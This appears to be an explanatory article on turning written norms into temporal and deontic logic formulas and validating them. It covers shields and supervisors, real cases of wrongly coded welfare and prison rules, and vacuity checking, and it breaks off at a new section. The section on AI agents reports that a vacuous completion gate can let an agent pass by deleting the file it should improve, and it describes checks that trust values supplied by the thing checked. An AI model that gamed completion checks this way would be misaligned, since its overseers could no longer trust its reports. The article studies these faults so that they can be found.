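# Validating formal norm specifications: vacuity, underspecification and review by people who are not logicians

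## How a written norm becomes a formula that software enforces

A norm is a rule about what must, may or must not happen, and it can come from law, ethics or social custom. People write norms in ordinary language and rely on readers' common sense to fill in what the text leaves out. Robots lack that common sense, so engineers who want a machine to follow a norm often first translate it into a formula of mathematical logic. Both the translation and the resulting formula are called a formalization. Software can then test each event against the formula, or stop the machine before it breaks the rule.

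The formula is usually written in temporal or deontic logic. Temporal logic has operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually", and engineers have long used it to specify how computer systems should behave. Deontic logic, which grew out of philosophy, has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. With either one, the software enforces the formula exactly, even if the formula mistranslates the norm. Validation means checking whether the formula expresses the intended meaning. This is difficult because the people who know the norm, such as lawyers or ethicists, seldom have any training in logic.

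For example, a care robot in a nursing home helps people get dressed and operates the curtains. One of its rules reads: when asked to open the curtain, open it within 30 minutes unless the user is underdressed.

### The curtain rule as a temporal formula

To translate the rule, someone must first identify the facts it depends on and give each a symbol. Ordinary words do not always map one to one onto symbols. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) worked through a longer nursing-home version of the rule in which the word "tells" occurs twice. The user tells the robot to open the curtains, and the robot tells the user why it will not. The first is a request and the second is a statement, so using one symbol for both would have made the formula wrong.

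The short version needs three symbols. *Request* and *open* stand for events: the user asks, the robot opens the curtain. *Underdressed* stands for a condition that holds or fails at a given moment, and the robot has to read it from a sensor. (Does a bathrobe count? The formula will not settle that. Whoever connects the symbol to the sensor will.) With these in hand, the rule becomes:

`G((request ∧ ¬underdressed) → F≤30 open)`

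The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the bracket on the left describes a moment when the user asks for the curtain and is not underdressed. This is the trigger, the condition that brings the duty into force. The arrow → means "if ... then". F means "eventually", at this moment or a later one, and ≤30 sets a limit of 30 minutes. G means "always", so everything inside it applies at every moment. The whole formula means that at every moment, if the user asks and is not underdressed, then the robot opens the curtain within the next 30 minutes.

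Without the time limit, the formula would belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), which also has X for "at the next moment" and U for "until". The limit makes it a formula of metric temporal logic (MTL). *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the same rule in SLEEC, a restricted "when ... then ... unless" language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. The paper's software rewrites the "unless" clause as "and not underDressed" in the trigger, as in the formula above.

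A formula of this kind is true or false of a trace, which is a record of events and conditions with their times. Four short traces illustrate this.

| What happens | The formula |
|---|---|
| 9:00, a dressed user asks. 9:12, the robot opens the curtain. | True |
| 9:00, a dressed user asks. At 9:30 the robot has still not opened the curtain. | False |
| 9:00, an underdressed user asks. The robot does nothing. | True |
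| 9:00, a dressed user asks. 9:05, she undresses. 9:20, the robot opens the curtain. | True |

The third trace makes the formula true because an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Feng and colleagues use a similar trace to explain their definitions. The fourth would probably surprise the person who wrote the rule. Under those definitions, the robot checks whether the user is dressed only once, at the moment of the request, so what she does afterwards makes no difference. If the robot had kept the curtain shut past 9:30 to protect her privacy, it would have broken the rule. The English sentence doesn't specify when the "unless" applies, but the formula has to, and the choice could easily go unnoticed.

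### The curtain rule as a duty

The deontic version puts an obligation operator, O, in front of the thing that the robot ought to do:

`(request ∧ ¬underdressed) → O(open within 30 minutes)`

Prohibition and permission can both be defined using the obligation operator O. An action p is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, O(¬p), and permitted, in the weak sense, if it is not forbidden, ¬O(¬p). Deontic logicians also write F for "forbidden", but temporal logic uses F for "eventually", so writing prohibitions as O(¬p) avoids confusion.

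The temporal formula describes what happens, so it is false if the robot misses the deadline. The deontic formula describes what ought to happen, so it stays true even when the robot fails. O(open) ∧ ¬open, "the robot ought to open the curtain and does not", therefore describes a violation, not a contradiction. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, chose a deontic logic over LTL partly for this reason. They wanted to express duties that arise only after another duty has failed, such as a duty to apologize for a broken promise, and they hold that LTL cannot represent these properly.

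Their logic, defeasible deontic logic, also requires a decision about the word "unless". A defeasible rule holds as long as no exception blocks it, and whoever writes the rule can express the exception in two ways. They can add a defeater, which in this logic only cancels a duty. The robot then has no duty to open the curtain while the user is underdressed, and may open it or leave it closed. Or they can add a second, stronger rule that obliges the robot *not* to open the curtain while the user is underdressed.

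"Open the curtain unless the user is underdressed" seems to imply that the curtain should not be opened when the user is underdressed. Troquard and colleagues argue that strictly it does not. Their test sentence is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Most hearers conclude that Ana will not attend if she is in Rome, yet a speaker can add without contradiction that she may still join remotely. The conclusion is a conversational implicature, something hearers supply, and the logical content of "A unless B" is only "if not B, then A". Troquard and colleagues therefore use separate symbols for an obligation to open the curtains and an obligation not to, because the absence of the first does not imply the second.

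The nursing-home original removes the doubt by spelling out what follows. If the user is undressed, the robot does not open the curtains and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Leaving distress and explanations aside, the authors of the curtain rule presumably want two formulas:

`G((request ∧ ¬underdressed) → F≤30 open)`

`G(underdressed → ¬open)`

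These two formulas can still conflict. Suppose that a dressed user asks for the curtain to be opened, the robot does not respond at once, and she then undresses and stays undressed for the next half hour. The robot is required to open the curtain by the deadline but forbidden to open it while she is undressed. The formulas also miss a case. Because *open* refers to the act of opening, a curtain that is already open when the user undresses violates neither formula.

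### Monitors, shields and normative supervisors

The simplest enforcer is a monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports violations. For the curtain rule, it waits for a request, checks the user's state of dress, and starts a clock if the trigger holds. Opening the curtain stops the clock. If the clock reaches 30 minutes first, the monitor reports a violation at that moment, which is when the violation occurs under Feng and colleagues' definitions. For the prohibition, it reports a violation whenever the robot opens the curtain on an underdressed user. The curtain is already open by then, so a monitor on its own cannot prevent violations.

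A shield prevents violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a shield for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The shield sits either before the learner, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, replacing the chosen action only if it is unsafe. In both positions, the shield should interfere as little as possible.

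Engineers compute the shield in advance. They turn the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states that tracks, for instance, how many minutes a request has gone unanswered, with some states marked safe. They add a coarse model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm then treats the combination as a game in which the environment moves, the system responds, and the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. Solving the game gives the set of positions from which the system can always avoid losing, and the shield permits only actions that stay inside that set. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge, while it can still stop. For the curtain, if the motor needs two minutes, the shield has to start it by minute 28 and prevent the robot from beginning a twenty-minute job at minute 15.

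This method handles safety specifications, rules whose every violation shows up within a finite part of the trace. The curtain rule qualifies because it has a 30-minute limit. With only "eventually", it would not, since a robot that has done nothing for a week might still open the curtain tomorrow. The method also needs the rule to be realizable, meaning that some controller can satisfy it no matter what its environment does. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on realizability to guarantee that the shield always has a safe action available.

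Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) review shielding in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* as a way to get provable safety both during learning and after deployment. However, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people often find a shield's decisions as hard to interpret as those of the learned system it guards. A nurse who watches the robot refuse to open a curtain may not be able to tell which rule stopped it, or whether that rule was the one the ethicists wrote down.

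The third kind of enforcer reasons about norms while the machine runs. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues describe one in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They built it for an agent that had learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man, and gave the agent one ethical rule, which was not to eat ghosts. In the ordinary game, eating a ghost during the short periods when ghosts are "scared" earns 200 points. At each move, the supervisor receives the state of the game and the list of possible actions. It translates the state into logical facts and the norms into rules, and passes both to a theorem prover. Some of the rules connect the abstract norm to concrete moves. For example, if a scared ghost is within reach to the north, moving north counts as eating it. The supervisor uses the prover's conclusions to remove forbidden actions from the list, and the agent takes the remaining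 action with the highest expected reward.

Sometimes no compliant action is left. For example, Pac-Man can end up in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side, where every available action counts as eating one. The supervisor then scores each action by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates, offers the agent the highest-scoring action or actions, and reports the violation. Because the score counts every rule equally, an action that breaks one serious norm beats an action that breaks two minor ones, other things being equal. An author who writes one prohibition as two rules can also double its influence without meaning to.

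In the longer study of 2022, which ran batches of 1,000 games, an unsupervised agent that tended to eat ghosts ate each of the two ghosts an average of 0.87 times per game. Under the supervisor, these averages fell to about 0.02. The agent's win rate barely changed, from 90.9% to 90.7%, but its average score dropped from about 1,608 to 1,210 because it no longer collected points for eating ghosts. These results are good, but the norm is only one short sentence, and every relevant fact about the maze is known exactly.

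Unlike a shield, the supervisor computes what is permitted as it runs and judges each action separately. The first difference lets its operators change a rule like the one about curtains without rebuilding anything. The second means that the robot can wait too long to follow such a rule. Waiting violates nothing one minute after a request, or even 20 minutes after, but by the time it becomes a violation, the robot may have no compliant action left. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanism for planning ahead would be desirable.

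Norms can also be applied while the agent is still learning. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, runs the supervisor during training and uses its conclusions to decide when to punish the agent. A later method, normative restraining bolts, also punishes violations. A post on AIhub explains that an earlier design, which rewarded compliance, could lead agents to put off their actual task. When norms are applied through training in this way, a wrong formula shapes the agent's behaviour, but people watching the trained agent can't see the formula.

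### What a proof of compliance proves

Verification is proving that a system satisfies a formula, taking the formula as given. Alshiekh and colleagues state the standard definition. Write L(S) for the set of traces that the system S can produce, and L(φ) for the set of traces that the formula φ allows. The system realizes the formula if and only if

`L(S) ⊆ L(φ)`

or, in words, if everything that the system can do is something that the formula allows. A shield comes with a proof of this kind, on the assumption that the coarse model of the environment is sound.

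Validation concerns a third set, N, which contains the traces that the norm's writers would accept. The formula is right if L(φ) equals N, and it can be wrong in two ways, sometimes both at once. If L(φ) contains traces outside N, the formula is underspecified and allows behaviour that the writers meant to exclude. If L(φ) leaves out traces that belong to N, the formula forbids behaviour that they meant to allow.

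N is not part of the definition of verification. If we delete the ¬ in front of *underdressed* in the first curtain formula and build a shield from the result, the same algorithm still guarantees that every trace of the shielded robot satisfies the formula, but the robot now has a duty to open the curtain for anyone who asks while underdressed. The certificate differs from the one for the right formula by one character. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who study how people misread LTL, write that tools in general "will blindly apply" a property that the user has misunderstood.

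In the Pac-Man experiments, Neufeld and colleagues proved that only two kinds of position leave their ghost-sparing agent without a compliant action. They then relaxed the norm so that only the blue ghost was off limits, and in the logs of 100 games they found another way for the agent to eat it. This happens when Pac-Man and the blue ghost enter the same cell at the same moment and the cell holds the pellet that makes ghosts scared. The game marks the ghost as scared after Pac-Man has moved but before it works out who eats whom, so Pac-Man eats the ghost. The move was compliant because the ghost was not scared when the agent chose it, so the rule about scared ghosts did not apply. The proof still holds, since it concerned positions with no compliant action, and here the agent had one and took it.

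They also deliberately produced the opposite error with an over-cautious set of norms that classified whole regions of the maze as dangerous, including food that Pac-Man needs to win. The agent ate no ghosts and won 0% of its games.

Nobody can prove that L(φ) equals N, because N has no formal description. If it had one, the engineers would have used it as the formula. N is found in the wording of the norm, the practice around it and the judgment of people who know the field, so validation has to rely on these sources or on a substitute, such as a list of scenarios with agreed verdicts.

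### Four faulty versions of the curtain rule

Each of the following starts from the pair of formulas for the curtain and goes wrong in a different way.

1. The trigger names a signal that the system never emits. The first formula becomes `G((curtain_button ∧ ¬underdressed) → F≤30 open)`, but the robot takes requests by voice and nobody ever installed a button. A dressed user asks for some daylight, and no rule obliges the robot to respond. She may wait all day.

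2. A second rule forbids opening the curtain for 40 minutes after any request: `G(request → G≤40 ¬open)`. Feng and colleagues use this very rule as an example. A dressed user who asks should have her curtain open within 30 minutes, and the robot may not open it for 40. If it obeys the ban, she sits in the dark, and each time she repeats the request the 40 minutes start again.

3. Nothing forbids opening the curtain while the user is underdressed. The first formula stands as it was and the second is missing. The robot may leave the curtain shut, or it may open it on a user who is half dressed, whether or not she asked, and let people outside see in.

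4. The condition is reversed, so that the duty applies exactly when the user is underdressed: `G((request ∧ underdressed) → F≤30 open)`, with no prohibition beside it. A dressed user can ask and get nothing. An underdressed user who asks gets an open curtain within half an hour, even if she is still undressed when it opens.

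## Wrong rules observed in running systems

The four faulty curtain rules are invented, but public agencies have run software with much the same faults for years. The best records come from welfare offices and prisons, where courts, auditors and journalists later investigated. The programmers at these agencies wrote ordinary code, or tables of conditions and outcomes, rather than temporal or deontic logic. This limits how far the cases apply to formulas, but less than one might expect, because many of the mistakes arose while people were working out what the text required, and a misreading produces a wrong rule in any notation.

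### Colorado's nine hundred rules

In September 2004 Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) to decide who gets food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers translated the eligibility rules into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. The legal scholar Danielle Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that code writers put over nine hundred incorrect rules into the system between its launch and April 2007. Her evidence is the state's release notes, in which officials recorded corrections to the tables.

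| The law | The coded rule | Date of correction |
|---|---|---|
| No income or asset limit of this kind applies to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer. | Deny them Medicaid if they exceed the limit. | March 2007 |
| Pregnant women can get Medicaid whether or not they are in an approved facility. | Deny Medicaid to pregnant women who are "not in an approved facility". | February 2005 |
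| A drug conviction does not bar anyone from food stamps unless a court found misuse of food stamps. | Stop food stamps for people with past drug problems. | February 2007 |
| Telephone charges count as a household expense. | Ignore phone bills. | April 2005 |
| College students must work twenty hours a week to get food stamps. | Pay students who work less. | July 2005 |

Most of these rules denied people something the law gave them, while the student rule paid people the law excluded. The drug rule reverses the law's default, rather like the curtain rule with the reversed condition. Under the statute, a person with a conviction is eligible unless a court has made a particular finding, but the code left out the finding and treated everyone with a conviction as ineligible.

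Citron blames much of the trouble on programmers who did not know the policy they were coding, and a 2005 review by the consultancy Deloitte explained part of it the same way. The law was also hard to translate into code. Unemployed adults without children could get food stamps for only three months, with six exceptions that cross-referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. Citron worries that a programmer facing such a rule will code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

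Nobody caught the errors before launch. EDS did not test the tables for policy mistakes, and the state tried the system in a few counties for only twenty days. After launch, county workers reviewed the computer's recommendations and issued the final decisions, so in principle they could have stopped a wrong rule from affecting anyone. Citron attributes their failure to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. This can't be the whole explanation, because some workers evidently knew that the rules were wrong and had no power to change them. Citron also reports that workers typed in fictitious data to get around the errors, and that officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

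Outside pressure got the tables corrected. Newspapers reported on people who had lost benefits, and an advocacy group, the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, brought a class action. Deloitte counted 175 distinct defects in the Medicaid table alone. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food-stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases, though these figures cover all errors, which can also come from wrong facts. Even after the *Denver Post* wrote about the cancer rule in May 2005, the state took almost two years to correct it.

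The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) notes that Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food assistance. Some applicants were left confused or without medical cover. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. The state still uses CBMS, and Deloitte now maintains the programming. According to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), the state has paid Deloitte between $30 million and $50 million a year since 2018.

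Colorado was an extreme case, but systems in other states also made errors. Citron describes a Californian system that, according to a class action, cancelled Medicaid for over 5,000 people because they had missed an annual review that no law required. Auditors in Texas ran six test applications for food stamps through that state's system and got the wrong answer in four. In New York, the menu on which applicants for food stamps had to choose their immigration status did not include "battered qualifying alien", a group that the law allowed to claim. In 2006 a federal court ordered the city's agencies to fix it. As with the curtain button that nobody installed, no applicant could trigger the rule for that group, so even a correct rule would never have applied to anyone.

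### Thirteen years of early releases in Washington State

Prisoners in Washington State can earn "good time", a reduction in their sentence for good behaviour. On 2 July 2002 the state's Supreme Court required the Department of Corrections to credit inmates with the good time they had earned in jail, and the department changed its software within days. The department's *"Good Time" Compliance Timeline* records that the new code contained "an inaccurate sequencing of applied good time". The software gave the credit but applied it in the wrong order, which made some sentences too short.

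The error went unreported for ten years, until December 2012, when a crime victim's family heard that the offender was about to go free. They thought the date looked too early, calculated it themselves and told the department. They could do this without reading any code because they knew the rule and had only one case to apply it to, and they had a strong reason to check.

The department took three more years to act. In December 2015 its staff were calculating release dates by hand, and it promised a software fix by 7 January 2016, according to the Washington State Department of Corrections' *Good Time Compliance FAQ* (2015). The Washington State Senate's *Investigation of Department of Corrections Early-Release Scandal* (2016) reports that over 3,200 prisoners were released early. Two former federal prosecutors who investigated for the governor put the number at nearly 3,000 and linked the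 releases to two deaths. One of them blamed the delay after 2012 on bad legal advice, indifference to public safety and bureaucratic inertia, as Jenkins reported in *'Incompetence' And 'Inexplicable Failure' Led To Early Release Of Inmates*.

The department corrected that rule, but in 2019 it discovered another miscalculation, which affected people who had gone back to prison after breaking the terms of their release. O'Sullivan and Brunner reported in *Corrections agency discovers sentence calculation problem* that the department had freed at least a dozen inmates too early or held them too long, and that officials were reviewing as many as 3,500 cases.

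A comparison with Colorado suggests that people find errors sooner when the errors harm someone. A cancer patient who loses her insurance complains, and a newspaper may print the story within months. A prisoner who is released too early has no reason to complain, and neither does a student who wrongly receives food stamps. Errors that benefit the person affected can therefore go unnoticed for a very long time, and so can small ones. Citron thinks that Colorado's wrong rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less catastrophic.

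For the same reason, these cases can't show how common wrong rules are. Officials found the nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado while under pressure from a court case and the press, and nobody knows how many they missed. Colorado is also not a random sample of benefits systems, because Citron was writing about failures, and scholars can't count errors that nobody has noticed. The cases do show that such errors can survive for years in systems that officials use every day, and that the people who suffer from them are often poor, ill or unable to check the calculation.

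### Robodebt: faithful code for an unlawful rule

In Colorado and Washington, officials set out to apply the law, but their software applied different rules. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributes most of the erroneous rules in American benefits systems to mistake or inattention. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from a pilot in April 2015 until November 2019, a computer calculated debts that welfare recipients did not owe, but the reason was different.

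The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how it happened, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's own overview. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight. The scheme started instead from the total that her employer had reported to the tax office. If she did not reply to the department's letter, or simply confirmed the total, the program spread it evenly:

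`assumed income per fortnight = reported income ÷ number of fortnights in the period`

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the second half. Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year. The program divides this by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight, so it records $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the thirteen fortnights when she had none, and calculates a debt. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

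The officials who designed the scheme intended it to use averaging, so this was not a programming error. In late 2014, before the system was built, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act, and in February 2015 ministers received a briefing that said the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing this proposal.

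The code matched the officials' design, but not the Act or the description that Cabinet had approved. The result of any validation would therefore have depended on whether it compared the code with the intentions of Parliament, Cabinet or the department. A check against the department's intentions would have found nothing wrong with averaging.

The Royal Commission found that Robodebt made some plain mistakes. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name, and treated certain allowances wrongly. Fixing all of these would still have left the scheme's main rule unlawful.

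In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, independently reviewed the scheme's business rules, including that one, and wrongly concluded that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled his office. But he also had the lawyers' 2014 warning, along with an explanation of it that the Royal Commission found unconvincing, and he decided not to question the legality of averaging in his report. Ministers then cited that report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Expert review depends on the reviewers having an accurate account of the norm and being willing to pursue doubts about whether the rules comply with it.

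People outside the department had seen the problem much sooner. By the turn of 2017, recipients, journalists and the national council of welfare organizations were describing wrong debts. Members of an administrative tribunal set individual debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department corrected the individual cases but kept using the method. Two Federal Court cases in 2019 and an opinion from the government's own Solicitor-General brought the practice to an end. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies that automate decisions open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. That would help against both kinds of fault, provided the experts compare the rules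 with the statute and not with the agency's summary of it.

### Completion checks for AI agents

Agencies have started trying artificial intelligence for the same work. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a US state agency that claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If so, outsiders may have no equivalent of Colorado's decision tables to read and correct.

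People who build AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, have made some attempt to find faulty checks before anyone complains. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) studied the gates in their own agent software. A gate is ordinary code that decides whether the agent has finished, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own claim. The paper calls a gate vacuous if it reports success when the thing it should check is missing. An agent can pass such a gate by deleting the file it was supposed to improve.

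They test the gate by deliberately damaging a piece of work and checking whether the gate still accepts it. A program makes the cruder changes, and an automatic check of its source code ensures that it cannot consult the gate. For subtler faults, such as two documents that no longer agree, they use five AI models that have seen only the task's stated purpose. In both cases, the kind of change determines in advance that the result is bad, so the gate's verdict plays no part in the scoring.

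The paper reports 47 vacuous gates in code that had already shipped and passed review. It gives the size of its catalogue as 69 loops (a loop is an agent with its gate and its budget) and elsewhere refers to a corpus of 57 drawn from it. Because the paper counts defects by gate and its sample by loop, the 47 can't safely be converted into a percentage. The figure also doesn't measure how many bad results got through the faulty gates.

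One of these gates was meant to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from the same list of references it used to decide whether a citation was genuine. An invented case in a law report that was not on the list did not match the pattern, so the gate let it pass unchecked. The rule "every citation you find must be genuine" held because the gate had not found the invented citation.

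Bhardwaj and colleagues then repaired the gates and retested them with 209 damaged results. The gates accepted none, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.8%, but the same collection of tests had guided the repairs. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the gates, the gates wrongly accepted 23.3% of it. They acknowledge that the earlier figure measured how far the repairs had exhausted the tests' ability to find new errors, and that all the numbers describe their own gates. The 23.3% is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate of agent checks in general, still less of legal rules. The jump from zero is the more useful result, because anyone who repairs a rule until it passes a fixed list of scenarios can overestimate its reliability in the same way.

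A later audit found three checks with a different fault, which the paper calls self-attestation. Each check applied a strict criterion, but to a value supplied by the thing being checked. One was supposed to record which gate had run, but it took that information from the gate itself. Damaging the agent's work cannot expose this kind of fault, because the mistake is in the code that reads the work.

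## What automatic checks prove: satisfiability, vacuity and realizability

Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired gates failed on kinds of damage that the earlier tests had not included, which is a common weakness of testing by example. A program can test a temporal logic formula differently, by reasoning about all of the formula's possible traces at once. Chip designers have run such tests since the 1990s, and anyone with a norm written as a formula can run them too, often before the robot exists. But the software has no access to N, the set of traces that the norm's writers would accept. It can only check the formula on its own, against a model of the robot, or against what the robot's environment might do.

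### Satisfiability, and rules that nothing can break

A formula is satisfiable if at least one possible trace makes it true. If a set of rules is unsatisfiable, no robot can follow all the rules under any circumstances. To check satisfiability, a program turns the formula into an automaton whose states record which duties are outstanding, then searches it for an infinite path. If there is no such path, the automaton is empty and the formula is unsatisfiable.

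The second faulty curtain rule, which bans opening for 40 minutes after a request, is a good example if we shorten the times. Let *r* stand for a request from a dressed user, and let time move in steps. One rule requires the robot to open the curtain at the step of the request or the next step, and the other forbids it to open the curtain at either step.

`G(r → (open ∨ X open))`

`G(r → (¬open ∧ X ¬open))`

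The automaton needs two states. In *idle*, no request is waiting. A step without a request leads back to *idle*, and a step with a request leads to *waiting* if the curtain stays shut. From *waiting*, the deadline requires an opening in the next step but the ban forbids it, so *waiting* is a dead end. The automaton can still stay in *idle* for ever, so the program reports that the rules are satisfiable. Its example is a trace in which no dressed user ever asks.

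Adding the formula `F r`, "at some point a dressed user asks", changes the answer. The program now accepts a path only if it contains a request, so staying in *idle* forever no longer counts. The only other path ends in *waiting*, so the automaton is empty. The two rules contradicted each other from the start, but the plain test passes if any trace satisfies them, even one in which neither rule ever comes into force.

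The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, because its states record combinations of duties. For LTL, the search can build states as needed, so the memory required grows polynomially with the formula's length (the problem is PSPACE-complete). Time limits make the problem harder. A limit of 1,000 minutes takes four digits to write, but an automaton that counts minutes needs about a thousand states to track it. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) uses metric interval temporal logic (MITL), a form of MTL that excludes single-instant time limits. Satisfiability for MITL is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially in the worst case.

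A rule can also have the opposite fault and be true of every trace, so that nothing could break it. The same program detects this by testing the negation, because φ is always true exactly when ¬φ is unsatisfiable. Even people who know logic write such rules. In an online survey, Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalize a requirement about a car: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed *v* goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One respondent with a background in formal logic wrote:

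`F≤30((v > 100) → G≤20(v > 100))`

The formula requires the "if ... then" statement to be true at at least one moment in the first 30 seconds. If the car's speed is 100 or below at any moment in that time, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the statement is true. If the car is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the statement is true at the start. Every car therefore satisfies the formula, including a parked one. The respondent should have written "and" instead of "if ... then".

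### Vacuous passes in model checking

A model checker searches a model of a system for traces that break a formula. If it finds one, it prints the trace so an engineer can see what went wrong. If it finds none, most model checkers report only a pass, with no supporting evidence. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi discuss why engineers should be suspicious of a pass as well as a failure.

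One reason is that the trigger may never occur. Beatty and Bryant called this "antecedent failure" in 1994. The curtain rule has this fault when the model has no button, because no trace can then break the rule.

Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, developed a more general test in papers of 1997 and 2001. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, restate the definition. Suppose that a model M satisfies a formula φ, and let ψ be some part of φ. Write φ[ψ ← x] for the formula that results from putting x in place of ψ. Then ψ does not affect φ in M if

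`M satisfies φ[ψ ← x] for every formula x`

and M satisfies φ vacuously if φ has at least one part that does not affect it.

Nobody can try every x, but if ψ occurs only once, a single replacement is enough. It depends on the polarity of ψ, which is positive if ψ stands under an even number of negations and negative if it stands under an odd number. The left side of an arrow counts as one negation. Making a positive part true more often can only help the whole formula, so *false* is the hardest replacement for it to survive. For a negative part, the hardest replacement is *true*. If M satisfies the formula with the hardest replacement, it satisfies it with all the others. The correct first formula for the curtain, `G((request ∧ ¬underdressed) → F≤30 open)`, gives these three tests:

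| Part | Polarity | Replacement | Meaning of the new formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| `F≤30 open` | positive | false | No dressed user ever asks. |
| `request` | negative | true | Whenever the user is dressed, the curtain opens within 30 minutes. |
| `underdressed` | positive | false | The curtain opens within 30 minutes for anyone who asks, dressed or not. |

*Underdressed* is positive because it is under two negations, the ¬ and the left side of the arrow. If the robot's model satisfies any of the new formulas, the part the checker replaced has no effect. For the version with the missing button, the first test becomes "no dressed user ever presses the button". The model satisfies this, so the checker reports a vacuous pass.

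When a new formula fails, the model checker prints a trace that violates it, which engineers call an interesting witness. In the trace for the first line of the table, a dressed user asks and the robot, following the original rule, opens the curtain in time. A nurse can read such a trace without knowing any logic. The procedure needs about one extra run of the model checker for each part of the formula, so it takes at most the time of the ordinary check multiplied by the formula's length.

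The best-known figure on vacuity comes from the IBM group. As quoted by Gurfinkel and Chechik, the group wrote in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure summarizes industrial experience, and the quoted statement doesn't give the number of designs or formulas behind it. The group was also proposing a remedy for the problem it described. Because the 20% includes faults in the model, it is not the share of mistranslated formulas. It does show that experienced engineers get vacuous passes often enough to need a routine check.

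Vacuity checking has become more useful now that software writes formulas. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods for generating hardware specifications with language models often produce vacuous ones. The paper's system, which mainly uses GPT-4o, applies vacuity rules to discard such formulas before passing the rest to a model checker.

### Parts that occur more than once

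The shortcut fails when the same part occurs both positively and negatively. Take a rule that a user's refusal stands once she has given it:

`G(refused → X refused)`

The first *refused* is negative and the second is positive, so no single replacement makes the formula hardest to satisfy at both places. Replacing both with *true*, or both with *false*, gives a formula that is always true. But the rule isn't trivial, because a trace breaks it if she refuses at one moment and the refusal is gone at the next.

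The definition then requires a search through other replacements, and the result can depend on irrelevant details of the model. Suppose a model's only symbol is *refused*, which is true at every moment. Every formula x built from this symbol has the same value throughout, so `G(x → X x)` is always true and, by the definition, *refused* does not affect the rule. Now someone adds an unrelated symbol, *lamp*, that alternates between true and false. Replacing *refused* with *lamp* makes the formula false, so the rule no longer counts as vacuous.

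Armoni and colleagues pointed out this kind of oddity in 2003 and proposed trace vacuity as an alternative. It replaces the part being tested with a fresh symbol that may take any value at each moment. The refusal rule then gets the same verdict with or without the lamp, because the fresh symbol can switch between true and false on its own. According to Gurfinkel and Chechik, this stronger test for LTL is in the same complexity class as ordinary model checking.

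Vacuity is harder to define and check in logics that can also describe alternative futures. CTL, for instance, can express the rule that a user must always have some way to cancel. Under the older definition, deciding whether a part that occurs several times affects a CTL formula is co-NP-complete (an earlier result restated by Ankireddy and colleagues), so no known method is fast in every case. Gurfinkel and Chechik found that trace vacuity is again sensitive to irrelevant changes in these logics. Their own definition avoids this problem. Checking it is EXPTIME-complete for CTL in general, but no harder than model checking for large groups of formulas that they identify.

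### Alarms that do not matter

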